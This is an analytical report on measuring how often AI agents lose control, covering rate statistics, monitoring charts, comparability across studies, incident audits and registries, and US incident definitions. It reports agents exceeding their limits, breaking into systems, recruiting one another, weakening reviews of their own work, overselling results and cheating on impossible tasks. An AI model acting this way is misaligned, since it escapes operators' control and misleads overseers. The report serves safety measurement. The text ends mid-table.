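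Lower costs allow more runs. The median successful run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so a fixed budget now pays for about two and a half times as many successful runs. Total exposure could therefore grow quickly even if developers reduced the risk per run.

Average harm is the hardest of the three to estimate because a few extreme events may dominate it. Suppose one event in 10,000 costs $10 million, which adds $1,000 to the average cost of an event. A company with 1,888 events in a year, as in the opening example, has only a 17% chance of seeing at least one of these. In most years, its recorded average would therefore be $500 when the true average was $1,500, and any trend in recorded harm would mostly reflect changes in the ordinary events.

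### How many runs a comparison needs

Differences between versions can also be due to chance, particularly when failures are rare. Statistical power is the probability that a comparison detects a difference that really exists. By convention, analysts aim for 80% power and accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If the two versions have rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent runs needed for each version is about:

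n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The constant 7.85 comes from the two conventions. The table applies the formula to a doubling of the rate.

| Old rate | New rate | Runs needed per version | Expected events in both versions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 | 59 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | 69 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 | 71 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 71 |

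Detecting a doubling in the rate of a rare failure takes about 70 occurrences, however many runs that requires. If the rate doubles from 1 in 1,000 runs to 2 in 1,000, an evaluator who runs each version only 1,000 times should expect one failure from the safer version and two from the more dangerous one. In 39% of such comparisons, the more dangerous version would have no more failures than the safer one, so a report of "no significant increase" from a test this small is almost no evidence that the risk hasn't doubled.

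More runs are needed if they share situations. With 100 runs on each task, different tasks for each version, and a correlation of 0.01 between runs of the same task, the number needed rises from 23,500 to about 47,000. Giving both versions the same tasks removes much of this extra noise if the same tasks are risky for both.

Counting all attempts, including blocked ones, can reduce the number of runs needed to detect a change in risk. Suppose one run in 100 contains an out-of-scope attempt and the barrier lets one attempt in ten take effect, so one run in 1,000 has an effect. If the agent became twice as likely to try, an evaluator would need 23,500 runs per version to detect the change by counting effects, but only 2,300 by counting attempts. This assumes that the new version's attempts are no more likely to get through, but newer models tend to be more skilled.

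### Monitoring a rate over time

The operator of a deployed agent needs a rule for deciding when a high weekly count of events is a sign of increased risk rather than chance. Manufacturers have used control charts for this since the 1920s. Suppose an operator makes 20,000 runs a week and usually sees one event per 1,000 runs, or 20 a week. If the events are independent, the weekly count has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5. The usual upper limit is three standard deviations above the average, so the operator investigates any week with 34 or more events. If the underlying rate hasn't changed, a count that high occurs about once in seven years.

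If the rate doubles, the chart has an 85% chance of raising an alarm in the first week. It detects small changes much more slowly. If the rate rises by a quarter, to 25 events a week, the weekly count exceeds the limit only about one week in 20.

A cumulative sum chart detects small rises sooner because it adds up the excess from week to week. Each week the operator takes the number of events, subtracts 22.4 (a value between the old rate and the higher rate they want to detect), and adds the result to a running total, which is reset to zero whenever it becomes negative. Setting the alarm at a total of about 19 gives roughly as few false alarms as the first chart, but detects the rise to 25 events after about seven weeks on average instead of 20. If events are so rare that most weeks have none, the operator can chart the number of runs between events.

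Both charts assume that events don't cause one another. In the Hugging Face incident, about 700 agents joined a single attack. Counting each agent separately would put the total above any limit, but it wouldn't show that the next week would be worse. An operator can therefore chart separate incidents as well as affected runs. Reporting delay is a problem here too, because the data for the latest week is always incomplete.

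Checking results repeatedly during an evaluation raises the chance of a false alarm. A significance test at the 5% level, run once, has a 5% chance of showing a difference when there is none. If evaluators run it after each of five equal batches and stop as soon as it shows a difference, that chance rises to about 14%, and with 20 batches to about 25%.

Sequential tests are designed for repeated checking. In the version that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the evaluator keeps a running ratio of how well two hypotheses explain the data. An evaluator testing whether a rate is still one in 1,000 or has doubled starts the ratio at 1, then multiplies it by 2 after each run with an event and by about 0.999 after each clean run. If the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real doubling, the test ends with "doubled" when the ratio reaches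 16 and with "unchanged" when it falls to 0.21.

Five events in the first 690 runs would be enough to conclude that the rate has doubled, and about 1,560 runs from the start without an event would be enough to conclude that it has not changed. On average, the test takes about 4,400 runs if the rate has not changed and 4,900 if it has doubled. A comparable test with a fixed number of runs takes about 8,000. These figures are lower than the 23,500 in the earlier table because the evaluator already knows the old rate and is looking only for a rise.

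AISI has released a tool, optstop, which continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and ends it where the estimates are precise or stable enough. Ending a test because the estimate is precise is generally safer than ending it because the result looks striking. When failures are rare, though, early estimates can look stable because no failure has occurred yet.

### Breaks in the series

A chart is only meaningful while it measures the same thing. When the developer changes the model, the safeguards, the monitor or the test, the old baseline no longer applies.

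Better monitoring is an especially misleading change because it makes an improving agent look worse. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began monitoring the full record of every tool-using run of Astra inside the company, and it added a similar system for customers. If a new monitor catches 80% of failures where the old one caught 20%, and the true failure rate halves at the same time, the number of detected failures per run doubles.

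Results from before and after a new safeguard also aren't directly comparable, because the safeguard can reduce out-of-scope effects without any change in the agent. The operator should therefore chart blocked attempts alongside those effects.

Breaks can also be hard to see. OpenAI cautions in its system card that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones because its policies, graders and datasets change. Its figures for older models may also come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. A reader who compared the score in Sol's own card with Astra's could therefore find a trend that came partly from changes in the grading.

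The remedy is to measure the same agent before and after the change. When OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests on 22 September, it ran Astra on the new versions and published those results too. If an agent fails 4% of the old test and 6% of the new one, the difference of two percentage points comes from the test. A later model that fails 5% of the new test has therefore improved on that agent, although a chart that ignored the change of test would show a rise from 4% to 5%. When the monitor changes, the operator can run the old and new ones on the same logs for a few weeks. When the model changes, the operator can keep a small, randomly chosen share of the work on the old version, so that both versions get the same mix of tasks and users under the same safeguards in the same weeks.

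## Why failure rates from different tasks and deployments do not compare

When one operator tests two versions of an agent side by side, both get the same tasks, safeguards and rules for counting failures. Rates from different organisations usually come from different tasks, safeguards and counting rules. Ying and colleagues (2026) measured loss of control in 62% of runs in their high-risk settings. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) recorded blocked actions in 33% of trials. Researchers who searched 8,600 transcripts of real coding sessions found severe evasion of oversight in 1.9%. *Test-time reasoning effort and unauthorized tool use in language-model agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) found no unauthorised tool call in 840 runs.

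| Source | Event counted | Rate | Limit on each run | Could the action take effect? | Detected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Unauthorised change to the environment | 62% | Number of turns | Yes | Fixed rule applied to the environment |
| Davidovich and colleagues | Operation that a security policy denied | 33% | Time limit for each task | No, by definition | System logs |
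| Coding transcripts | Severe weakening of checks on the agent's work | 1.9% | None fixed | Depended on the user's safeguards | Language model reading the transcript |
| Xu and Wu | Call to a forbidden tool | 0% | 20 or 32 rounds of tool use | Yes, in two of three conditions | Program reading the tool log |

These rates can't be used to rank the agents by risk, because each measures a different event and an agent whose disposition stayed the same could have very different rates under the four sets of conditions.

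### Units and budgets

A failure rate per answer can be compared with a rate per tool call only if the number of calls per answer is known. Suppose one agent oversteps on 1% of the answers it submits and another on 0.2% of its tool calls. If the first makes 12 tool calls for each answer, its rate is about 0.08% per call, less than half the second agent's rate, even though its reported rate is five times higher.

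Davidovich and colleagues' data show how the choice of what to count can change a comparison. They tested 12 combinations of a model and the software that runs it on 89 command-line tasks. Under their strictest security policy, agents could reach only approved internet addresses, write only to certain folders and never act as administrator. Network denials occurred in 500 trials and denials of administrator rights in 283, a ratio of 1.8. But agents kept retrying the network, so trials with network denials averaged 10.5 of them, while trials with denials of administrator rights averaged 1.4. Counting denials instead of trials raises the ratio to about 13.

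Some of the 17 attempt units that Bouke found can't be converted into one another without the logs. One evaluation limits its agents to 9,000 seconds, another limits tokens, and a third limits hours. Zhao, writing about language model reliability, points out that even "one task" needs a definition. Resolving a billing dispute may take several turns, and the evaluator has to decide how to count a dispute that the agent hands to a person.

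The attempt budget changes the failure rate even when the unit is the same. Among the evaluations that Bouke examined, one allows 15 turns and another up to 150. If an agent has a constant 0.1% chance of overstepping on each turn and nothing else ends the run early, its failure rate would be 1.5% over 15 turns and 13.9% over 150. If agents behave the same way whatever their budget, a test with a smaller budget than the deployment can only understate the risk per run.

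### Feasible tasks and open boundaries

Agents encounter barriers more often when a task has no permitted solution. Davidovich and colleagues checked whether each task could be solved under their strictest policy. The benchmark's own solution still worked for 50 tasks, and they wrote a permitted alternative for another 32. The remaining seven had no permitted solution.

| Tasks under the strictest policy | Number of tasks | Trials with at least one blocked action |
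|---|---|---|
| Original solution still works | 50 | 14.4% |
| Only a different solution works | 32 | 51.6% |
| No permitted solution | 7 | 67.8% |

An evaluator who used only the first group of tasks would report a rate almost five times lower than one who used only the last, for the same agents under the same policy. Davidovich and colleagues describe this as an association, not a cause, because the groups may differ in other ways. General difficulty probably does not explain the gap between the first two groups, since the agents solved 73.8% of the first and 70.3% of the second without restrictions.

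The 33% overall rate also includes actions that the agent had no reason to think were forbidden. Davidovich and colleagues built the policy into the environment without telling the agents, so the agents discovered each limit only when an operation failed. An agent that tried to download a file from a blocked address may have been taking an ordinary step. Bouke treats the 33% as a measured rate of blocked out-of-scope attempts. The figure fits that definition, which doesn't depend on intent, but it can't be compared with the 92% of runs in which Ivanov's agents tried to cheat after a clear warning not to.

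The share of attempts that the environment lets through can matter even more. The event rate, e = ab, depends as much on the boundary yield, b, as on the attempt disposition, a. The table shows one agent, which makes an out-of-scope attempt 5% of the time, in two environments. The last column assumes that only an out-of-scope effect ends a run early.

| Environment | a | b | Event rate per attempt | Risk over 20 attempts |
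|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict barriers | 5% | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Weak barriers | 5% | 80% | 4% | 56% |

The event rate differs by a factor of 40 although the agent's disposition is the same. The comparison can also rank two agents in the wrong order. An agent that makes out-of-scope attempts 1% of the time has an event rate of 0.8% behind the weak barriers, which is eight times the rate of the 5% agent behind the strict ones.

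A test in a well-sealed environment therefore understates the rate of effects in a more open deployment. Incident reports have the opposite bias, because blocked attempts rarely lead to a report. In 20 of the 22 incidents in Bouke's audit, the environment let an out-of-scope effect happen, and 19 involved open internet access from an environment that was meant to be isolated. Because of this bias, neither number is a valid estimate of b.

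### Scoring, detection and severity

A change in the scoring rule can change a rate without any change in behaviour. On one of Davidovich and colleagues' tasks, the original checker overstated failure because it looked for a tool in only one place, which the security policy had made read-only. It recorded a success rate of 0% over 36 trials. When the researchers broadened the check to accept the tool in the agent's own workspace, the success rate on the same trials rose to 80.6%.

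The same experiment probably understates how often agents stopped safely. Davidovich and colleagues count a failed run as an early stop if it ended among the fastest tenth of runs on that task. On solvable tasks, early stops rose only from 2.4% of runs without restrictions to 2.7% under the strictest policy, and Bouke suggests the chance of a safe stop was near zero once an agent had been blocked. But if an agent worked for half an hour and then honestly reported that it could not finish, the run would count as a wrong solution.

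Evaluators also disagree about whether safety should count separately from usefulness. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classifies 40 benchmarks and finds that 24 score safety alone. An agent can do well on such a benchmark by doing very little. Four benchmarks with several design differences also ranked models differently for safety, although four is too few to show which difference was responsible.

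Two deployments with the same true failure rate will have different reported rates if one has better detection. According to Bouke's record of the intrusion into the Australian statistics portal, it took place on 18 June 2026, OpenAI detected it on 11 August, and it was disclosed on 24 September. OpenAI's count of June incidents would therefore have been too low for almost eight weeks, and a count based on public information would have been too low for 14 weeks.

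People also have to decide which detected events to count. The 27 June alert that Axios reported would be one event for a company that counts alerts, but not for one that counts only evaluations it has to stop. Missed events lower a published rate and false alarms raise it, so whether the rate is too low or too high depends on which are more common.

Finally, a count gives serious and minor incidents equal weight. In Bouke's table of incidents, one row covers the agents that broke into Hugging Face and also reached an account at another service and systems belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company. Another row covers an agent that uploaded files to a public site to cite them.

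### Bouke's audit of incidents and evaluations

Bouke's audit is the most systematic study so far of how much of this information publications contain. It covers incidents and multi-step evaluations published between 1 January 2025 and 26 September 2026. Bouke included an incident only if the developer, the evaluator or a public body had reported it, and used press coverage as supporting evidence. He searched until two rounds of queries in a row produced nothing new, then answered a fixed set of questions about every item. A script used the answers to determine which of the model's hazards a reader could estimate.

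An evaluation treats an outcome as first-class if it gives the outcome a category of its own, instead of counting it under "failed".

| What the evaluation recorded or released | Evaluations, out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Out-of-scope effects or breaches of the task's specification | 87 |
| Safe stopping as a first-class outcome | 26 |
| Both of the above as first-class outcomes | 20 |
| Step-by-step records, at least in part | 26 |
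| Blocked attempts separately from effective ones, at least in part | 23 |
| Running out of budget separately from failing, at least in part | 20 |
| Everything needed to estimate all the hazards | 0 |

Bouke recorded 79 evaluations as not distinguishing runs that used up their budget from runs that failed. This probably overstates how many evaluators merged the two, because Bouke recorded "no" whenever a publication didn't mention the distinction. Either way, readers can't work out how many runs were still going at each attempt.

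The figure of 87 combines two kinds of event that Bouke did not separate. An agent that games a coding test violates the task's specification but may change nothing outside its limits, so some of these evaluations did not measure loss of control as defined here.

The 22 incident reports leave out different details. Nine don't make clear whether the agent could have completed its task within scope. Thirteen report that the agent carried on when it could have stopped or asked for help, and five don't mention stopping. Twelve of the incidents happened in evaluations, six in internal tests, three in training or evaluation set-ups with a route to public services, and only one in ordinary deployment. Developers watch their own tests more closely than they can watch their customers' work, so this split is poor evidence that tests are more dangerous than deployment.

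Coders agreed only moderately on the answers. A second coder, who did not see the first set of answers, agreed on 86% of incidents about whether several agents were involved, on 77% about safe stopping and on 55% about whether the task was feasible. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74, 0.62 and 0.33 respectively. In a sample of 30 evaluations, the coders agreed on the attempt unit only half the time, so two careful readers of the same publication often can't agree on what one attempt was.

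A third pass checked the original material for 50 evaluations and settled 550 answers. The settled answer matched the first coder's in 442 cases (80%). The other 52 evaluations had only one coder, so if the same error rate applies, about a fifth of their answers are wrong. Bouke also recalculated the totals with every doubtful answer resolved one way and then the other. Between 19 and 27 evaluations treated both outcomes as first-class, and as many as 90 could have merged exhaustion with failure. No evaluation met every condition in either calculation.

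A more basic objection is that Bouke grades other people's work by how well it fits Bouke's own model. Bouke acknowledges this and points to questions fixed in advance, the mechanical rule and the blind second coding. Those precautions protect against bias in answering the questions, but not in choosing them. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent ever crosses a boundary doesn't need to record safe stops, and it would be unfair to call the evaluation defective for omitting them. The finding that none of the 102 has every field is therefore about how well they fit the competing-hazards model.

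Some of the gaps would matter under any model, though. A rate means little without its unit and budget, and a count of effects doesn't show how often barriers prevented them.

### Reasoning effort: 7% in one record and zero in another

Two results from 2026 seem to contradict each other on whether agents overstep more at higher reasoning effort. In OpenAI's data on the Hugging Face incident, participation in the unauthorised message board rose with effort to about 7%, by Bouke's reading. In a passage quoted on Reece's blog (2026), OpenAI also reports that some agents pursued riskier strategies as they used more effort. But in a controlled experiment, Xu and Wu saw no unauthorised calls at either "low" or "max" effort.

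One study tested two public OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra in 504 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 336, with hypotheses and analyses fixed before the main data were collected. In each of 14 office scenarios, the agent had a clerical job, a written policy, a target and seven tools, one of which the policy reserved for someone else. Each scenario had three versions. In the first, the display showed that using the reserved tool would bring the agent closer to its target. In the second, the tool had the same effect, but the agent had to look up the rules to find this out. In the third, the tool did nothing for the target.

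Bouke's explanation is that Xu and Wu used tasks that were feasible and tools that the environment blocked. With b = 0, the agents could not have committed a violation however often they tried. OpenAI's agents faced impossible tasks and barriers that sometimes failed.

The part about blocking doesn't fit the experiment. Xu and Wu did not enforce the ban, and the forbidden tool worked in two of the three versions, or 560 of the 840 runs. They report that no agent made a forbidden call, accepted or rejected. The zero therefore reflects a, the disposition to try, and b can't explain it. Bouke's own table lists the study as recording attempted as well as completed calls.

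At maximum effort, agents looked up the rules for the target more often, which Bouke also interprets as a sign of blocked out-of-scope attempts. But the agents were allowed to use the lookup tool. Lookups rose 14.3 percentage points more in the version where the forbidden tool was useless than in the version where the agent could discover a benefit. The uncertainty range for that difference just includes zero, but the result gives no sign that the agents were looking for a loophole.

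Feasibility is a better explanation, though the deciding factor may be whether the agent has a legitimate way to leave undone what it can't do. Xu and Wu's instructions demanded that the agent complete 100% of the items, when honest work could complete only 80% to 90%. But the policy gave the agent an approved way to set aside the rest, and an agent that used it had done the job correctly. OpenAI's agents were mostly stuck on tasks that no model had ever solved, and they rarely gave up. GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% when Zhong and colleagues let it flag a task for a human, which supports this explanation. Xu and Wu's experiment can't test it, because every scenario included the approved way to set items aside.

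Run length may also contribute. In two scenarios, agents at maximum effort reached the limit of 20 rounds so often that Xu and Wu repeated the runs with a limit of 32, so more effort can evidently mean more attempts. If OpenAI's agents had a constant 0.1% chance of joining the message board at each attempt, the participation rate would be 0.5% in runs of five attempts and 7% in runs of 73. More effort would then raise the rate without making the agent more likely to join at any given attempt. A limit of 20 rounds would keep the rate below 2%. But even a 2% rate would produce about 17 events in 840 runs, so run length alone can't explain a count of zero.

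Several other differences remain:

- **The event.** Joining a message board is different from calling a tool that a written policy explicitly forbids.
- **The model.** OpenAI describes the internal research model behind most of its incident as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so size is not an obvious explanation, but its training may have differed.
- **Contact between agents.** OpenAI's agents could recruit one another, whereas Xu and Wu's had nobody to join.

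Chance is unlikely to explain why Xu and Wu saw no forbidden calls in their scenarios. For each combination of version and effort, they ran Terra 84 times and Sol 56 times, which gives upper bounds of 3.50% and 5.21% on the rate of forbidden calls. If the true rate were 7%, the chance of seeing none in 84 independent runs would be about 0.2%. But Xu and Wu say these bounds apply only to their 14 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of office work, agents could still overstep every time in up to 19% of office-work scenarios.

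The two results are compatible, but they measure different things. Xu and Wu's zero probably understates the risk for an agent that is stuck with no approved way to proceed. Because OpenAI's agents ran without the usual safeguards on a set of tasks that included many impossible ones, its 7% probably overstates the risk for a public product. Neither result isolates the effect of reasoning effort on an agent with an impossible task and nobody to talk to.

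### Failures in real coding sessions

The study of 8,600 coding transcripts used no simulations. The transcripts came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and from the researchers' own use of coding agents. The researchers looked for agents evading monitoring and overselling their work. An agent evades monitoring if it weakens or skips a check on its work without the user's permission, for example by merging code into a project's main version without the required approval. It oversells if its report would leave a reasonable user thinking the work was more complete or better tested than it was.

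Severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9% of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. The researchers counted a case as severe if the behaviour was blatant or its consequences were serious. Adding the two rates could count some sessions twice, because one session may contain both behaviours.

Claude Opus 5 judged each transcript against a written rubric. The researchers refined the rubric on 100 randomly chosen sessions and compared the judge's answers with a small human-labelled set. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued against every finding of severe misbehaviour and could overturn it.

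Most of these choices push the rates down. The second model could remove severe cases but not add ones the judge had missed. The rubric required the judge to treat a case as not severe when the transcript was ambiguous. The researchers also found lies by omission hard to catch, because proving one meant checking the whole transcript.

False positives matter more for a rare event than for a common one. Suppose the true rate of severe evasion is 1%, and the two models together catch 90% of real cases but wrongly flag 1% of the other sessions. The measured rate would be 0.9% plus 0.99%, or about 1.9%, and more than half of the flagged sessions would be mistakes. These error rates are invented, but a judge that had them would be too inaccurate for a measured rate of 2% to be taken at face value. Some users may also have been happy for the agent to skip a check but not said so, which would make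 the measured rate too high.

The sampling creates a larger uncertainty. If the 1.9% applies to all 8,600 transcripts, it represents about 163 sessions, and treating sessions as independent gives a margin of only 0.3 percentage points either way. But one user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion. Without that user's cases, the rate would be about 1%. The researchers suggest that this user stood out because the sessions contained explicit code review rules for the agent to evade.

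Many sessions required no review, so monitor evasion could not have happened in them. Including them in the denominator makes the 1.9% rate lower than it would be for a company that requires review of every change. If a quarter of the sessions required review, the rate among those sessions would be 7.6%. A company can't apply the 1.9% to its own work without knowing how its review rules compare with those in the sample.

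The transcripts don't rank models either. Each model had worked on a different, non-random set of sessions, and the researchers warn against comparing them.

Only some of the measured behaviors are loss of control as defined here. Merging code without approval counts because it is an out-of-scope effect, but overselling is a false statement to the user and may change nothing outside the agent's limits. A case can also be rated severe because it was blatant, even if a person caught it before it did any harm.

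### From the laboratory to real use

Real sessions have an advantage in external validity over most laboratory studies. Uuk and colleagues found that none of the 19 studies they assessed had high external validity. Three of them rated each study independently against a fixed list of questions and settled differences by majority vote. Such ratings involve judgement. The overall verdict on one property, situational awareness, moved from "highly implausible" to "weakly plausible" depending on how strictly they scored.

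Low external validity doesn't by itself show whether a laboratory rate is too high or too low. Uuk and colleagues think the gap between laboratory tests and real use may lead evaluators to underestimate the risk in real use. Their evidence would also be too reassuring if newer models are more dangerous than the older ones they covered. However, their selection of studies probably tilted the evidence towards alarming results, because they chose studies partly for their influence, and a striking demonstration attracts more attention than a null result like Xu and Wu's. They found the evidence weak despite this probable tilt.

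The coding transcripts would probably have better external validity, since the users, the code and the consequences were real, but the researchers controlled almost nothing. Ying and colleagues knew that their agents could finish every task within scope and that the unsafe tools worked. In contrast, it is often unclear from a transcript whether a task was feasible or what a barrier would have stopped.

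Ying and colleagues' 62% and the 1.9% from real sessions could both be right, even if both used the same definition of failure, because Ying and colleagues deliberately combined missing limits, time pressure and an unsafe tool. If that combination came up in 3% of real sessions, and agents overstepped in 62% of those sessions and in no others, the overall rate would be about 1.9%. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that laboratory tests exaggerate the danger by a factor of 33.

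## How unlike failures can be put on a common scale

Evaluators can make failures from different tests and deployments easier to compare by recording the same facts about every run, modeling how risk differs between tasks, or combining many test results into one score. None of these methods determines how much a minor failure should count relative to a serious one.

### One record for every run

Bouke proposes a record with one row per attempt, designed to let an analyst estimate every hazard in the competing-hazards model. Some fields stay the same throughout a run. The table shows their values for an invented run in which an agent has to complete a price list, but the missing prices are in another team's folder.

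| Field | What it records | Invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | The run, scenario, model and agent, and any group of runs that share a task or exchange messages | Run 12, price-list task, model M, agent 1, group 3 |
| Feasibility | Whether the agent can complete the task in scope, only out of scope, or not at all | Only out of scope |
| Budget | How many attempts the agent may make, and whether it knows | Six tool calls, not disclosed |
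| After the effect | Any detection, recovery or stop that followed an out-of-scope effect | The agent reported the change and staff reversed it |
| Source | Where to find the raw log | Path to the log file |

The other fields change from one attempt to the next. The second column below is only there to explain the example.

| Attempt | What the agent did | Event | Did an out-of-scope attempt take effect? | Did the agent try to stop? | Monitor |
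|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched its own folder | Continued | – | No | None |
| 2 | Tried to open the other team's folder | Blocked attempt | No | No | Observed |
| 3 | Tried to hand the task to a person | Continued | – | Yes, but the command failed | None |
| 4 | Changed a setting on the other team's folder | Out-of-scope effect | Yes | No | Observed |

The last mark in the log shows how the run ended, which here was in an out-of-scope effect. If the agent had used all six tool calls without reaching an ending, the mark would have been "censored".

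Two of the four attempts were out of scope and one of those two took effect, so this run alone would give a = 1/2, b = 1/2 and e = 1/4. The agent also tried to stop once and couldn't. Most benchmarks would reduce this to one failed task, and an incident report would probably describe only the fourth attempt. With the full record, analysts can count either effects or blocked attempts, depending on what they need. The evaluator has to collect the fields while the agent runs, because nobody can later reconstruct a blocked attempt that the environment didn't log.

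The proposal is almost untested. Bouke maps the record to three public benchmarks but demonstrates it on only one. He checked the estimator only for correctness, in a trial with a small model. Nobody has shown that different laboratories would fill in the record for the same run in the same way. They are most likely to disagree about the feasibility field, since Bouke's two coders often did.

A shared format also doesn't make the numbers comparable by itself. Bouke writes that his model gives evaluations "one structure, not one scale", because each evaluator keeps their own attempt unit. Hazards of 0.1% per tool call and 0.1% per minute fit the same column but may describe very different risks. If evaluators also recorded the time and the number of tool calls for each attempt, a reader could convert one into the other. Even then, operators' rules may differ. If one operator forbids internet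 use and another allows it, the same conduct is recorded as an out-of-scope effect for the first and as ordinary continuation for the second.

### What to publish when the full record stays private

Few developers are likely to release every row, so Bouke also gives two shorter lists. An evaluation should state its attempt unit, its budget and whether the agent knows the budget. It should count safe stops separately from failures, report the share of runs that used up their budget, and record out-of-scope attempts separately from effects. Evaluators should release step-by-step records, or at least the number of events at each attempt.

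An incident report should state whether the agent could have completed its task in scope, whether it had a way to stop and, if so, whether it used it. It should also give the kind of gap that allowed the effect, such as open internet access or an exposed password, the number of agents, any channel they shared, and the dates of the event, its detection and its disclosure. The dates help an analyst correct for late reports. A security vendor's co-founder writes in a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip that went undetected for 72 days.

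OpenAI's misalignment reports, which describe single cases, already contain much of this. Bouke quotes one from September 2026 about agents that wrote to an internal package repository without authorisation. OpenAI says the agents did this when they faced impossible tasks, specifically when required files were missing. Bouke could also establish from the report that several agents took part, that they carried on when they could have stopped, and which gaps in the environment allowed the effect. But like the other incident reports in his audit, it doesn't give the number of out-of-scope tries before the successful one.

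Bouke's incident list also omits exposure, the number of runs the developer made under the same conditions. Even if a developer supplied every item on the list, readers couldn't calculate how often such incidents happen.

One published figure does include a denominator. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic summary of an article sponsored by a security company, reports that an unnamed laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. If the incidents were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between one in 64,000 and one in 11,000.

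AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8.2% of its runs, about 1,900 times the laboratory's rate. The laboratory's agents weren't necessarily that much safer, because many of the 141,006 evaluations may have been short question-and-answer tests in which the agent had no route to a real system. A useful denominator would count only the evaluations in which the agent had tools and might have been able to reach a real system.

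### What an incident registry can compare

Registries put incidents from many organisations into one format. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public disclosures from 2022 to early September 2026. It started with 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, so several articles about one event produce one record. Each record needs a supporting quotation. It describes the system, how the event began, whether the agent itself acted, what followed and any safeguards mentioned in the source, and it marks details missing from the source as unknown.

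The registry separates how an event became public from whether anyone suffered a real consequence. These turn out to be closely related.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

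Realised harm occurs in 38% of the records, but that share mostly reflects which kinds of records are included. If researchers reported another 200 vulnerabilities that had harmed nobody, the share would fall to 27% even though no agent had become safer.

The same mix makes autonomy look more dangerous than the registry can establish. Among generative AI systems that acted themselves, 54% of records on fully autonomous agents involve realised harm, compared with 8% of records on assistants. However, attacks in the wild and failures with no attacker make up 33 of the 59 records on fully autonomous agents and only 7 of the 83 on assistants. Among the failures with no attacker, 13 of the 16 involving fully autonomous agents caused harm, as did all four involving assistants.

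Kumar and colleagues don't claim to measure risk. The registry has no count of runs or deployments, and they warn against using it to estimate failure rates or rank vendors. They don't know which tools the agent could use in any of the 487 cases. In 390 cases, the sources don't establish whether a safeguard worked. The largest source is one independent research site. Without its records, the share of cases with realised harm rises from 24% to 31% among systems that acted themselves. The researchers disclose as a conflict of interest that their employer sells security products for agents.

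The registry is more useful for deciding what to test. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a benchmark whose 1,054 cases all contain an instruction that an attacker planted. The registry has 92 failures with no attacker, including destructive commands and messages that nobody had asked the agent to publish, so an agent with a perfect score on InjecAgent could still fail in these ways.

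### The US definition of a control incident

Three US agencies have focused on defining the event. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued ten voluntary practices on 16 October 2026 with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies call these agents "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

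A control incident is a significant breach of the operator's limits that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies also define a near miss, an event that carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of such an incident but didn't become one. The agencies don't count it as a control incident when an agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in a web page.

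Bouke counts an out-of-scope action whatever prompted it, so the two definitions can give very different totals for the same logs. Suppose an operator finds 100 out-of-scope effects. Attackers caused 40 of them, and 30 of the rest were too small to be significant. Bouke would count all 100, and the US agencies would count 30. The US definition is better for studying what agents do on their own initiative, but applying it requires finding out why the agent acted. According to the sponsored article that Lebanon24 summarises, the reason is often unknown when an incident happens, whereas the agent's permissions and actions are in the logs.

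Some of the practices would improve measurement. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should define each agent's permitted actions, which would reduce later arguments about what was out of scope. It says they should also place decoys to reveal agents that have exceeded their limits, and attack their own monitors to test them. Those tests could help estimate the share of events a monitor catches. Lebanon24 adds that operators should log actions the system refused, which would supply the count of blocked attempts that most incident reports lack.

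The practices call for organisations to share information about incidents and near misses with NIST and NSA. The agencies could then count failures, but to calculate a failure rate they would also need organisations to report how many runs could have led to an incident.

Even the number of incidents is still uncertain. According to the TechRadar piece, four leading laboratories disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October 2026, while its author's own tally of laboratory reports and documented instances is over 80. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop in May had asked for common formats for incident reports and consistent terms for classifying incidents.

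### Estimating sparse tasks from the whole group

Even with good records, most tasks will have few runs and fewer events, so estimating each task's risk separately would give very noisy results. If 100 tasks all carried a 2% risk and the evaluator ran each 20 times, about 33 of them would show a rate of 5% or more by chance. Combining all the runs into one rate removes this noise but also hides any real differences between tasks.

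A hierarchical model is a compromise between these. It assumes that each task has its own rate and that all the rates come from a shared distribution, which the analyst estimates from all the tasks together. The beta-binomial model that Bay and Yearick (2026) applied to repeated answers has this structure. With a beta distribution, the estimate for one task is:

(α + events) / (α + β + runs)

Suppose the tasks as a group give α = 2 and β = 98, for an average rate of 2%. The shared distribution then has the same influence as 100 extra runs at that rate.

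| Events | Runs | Rate from this task alone | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
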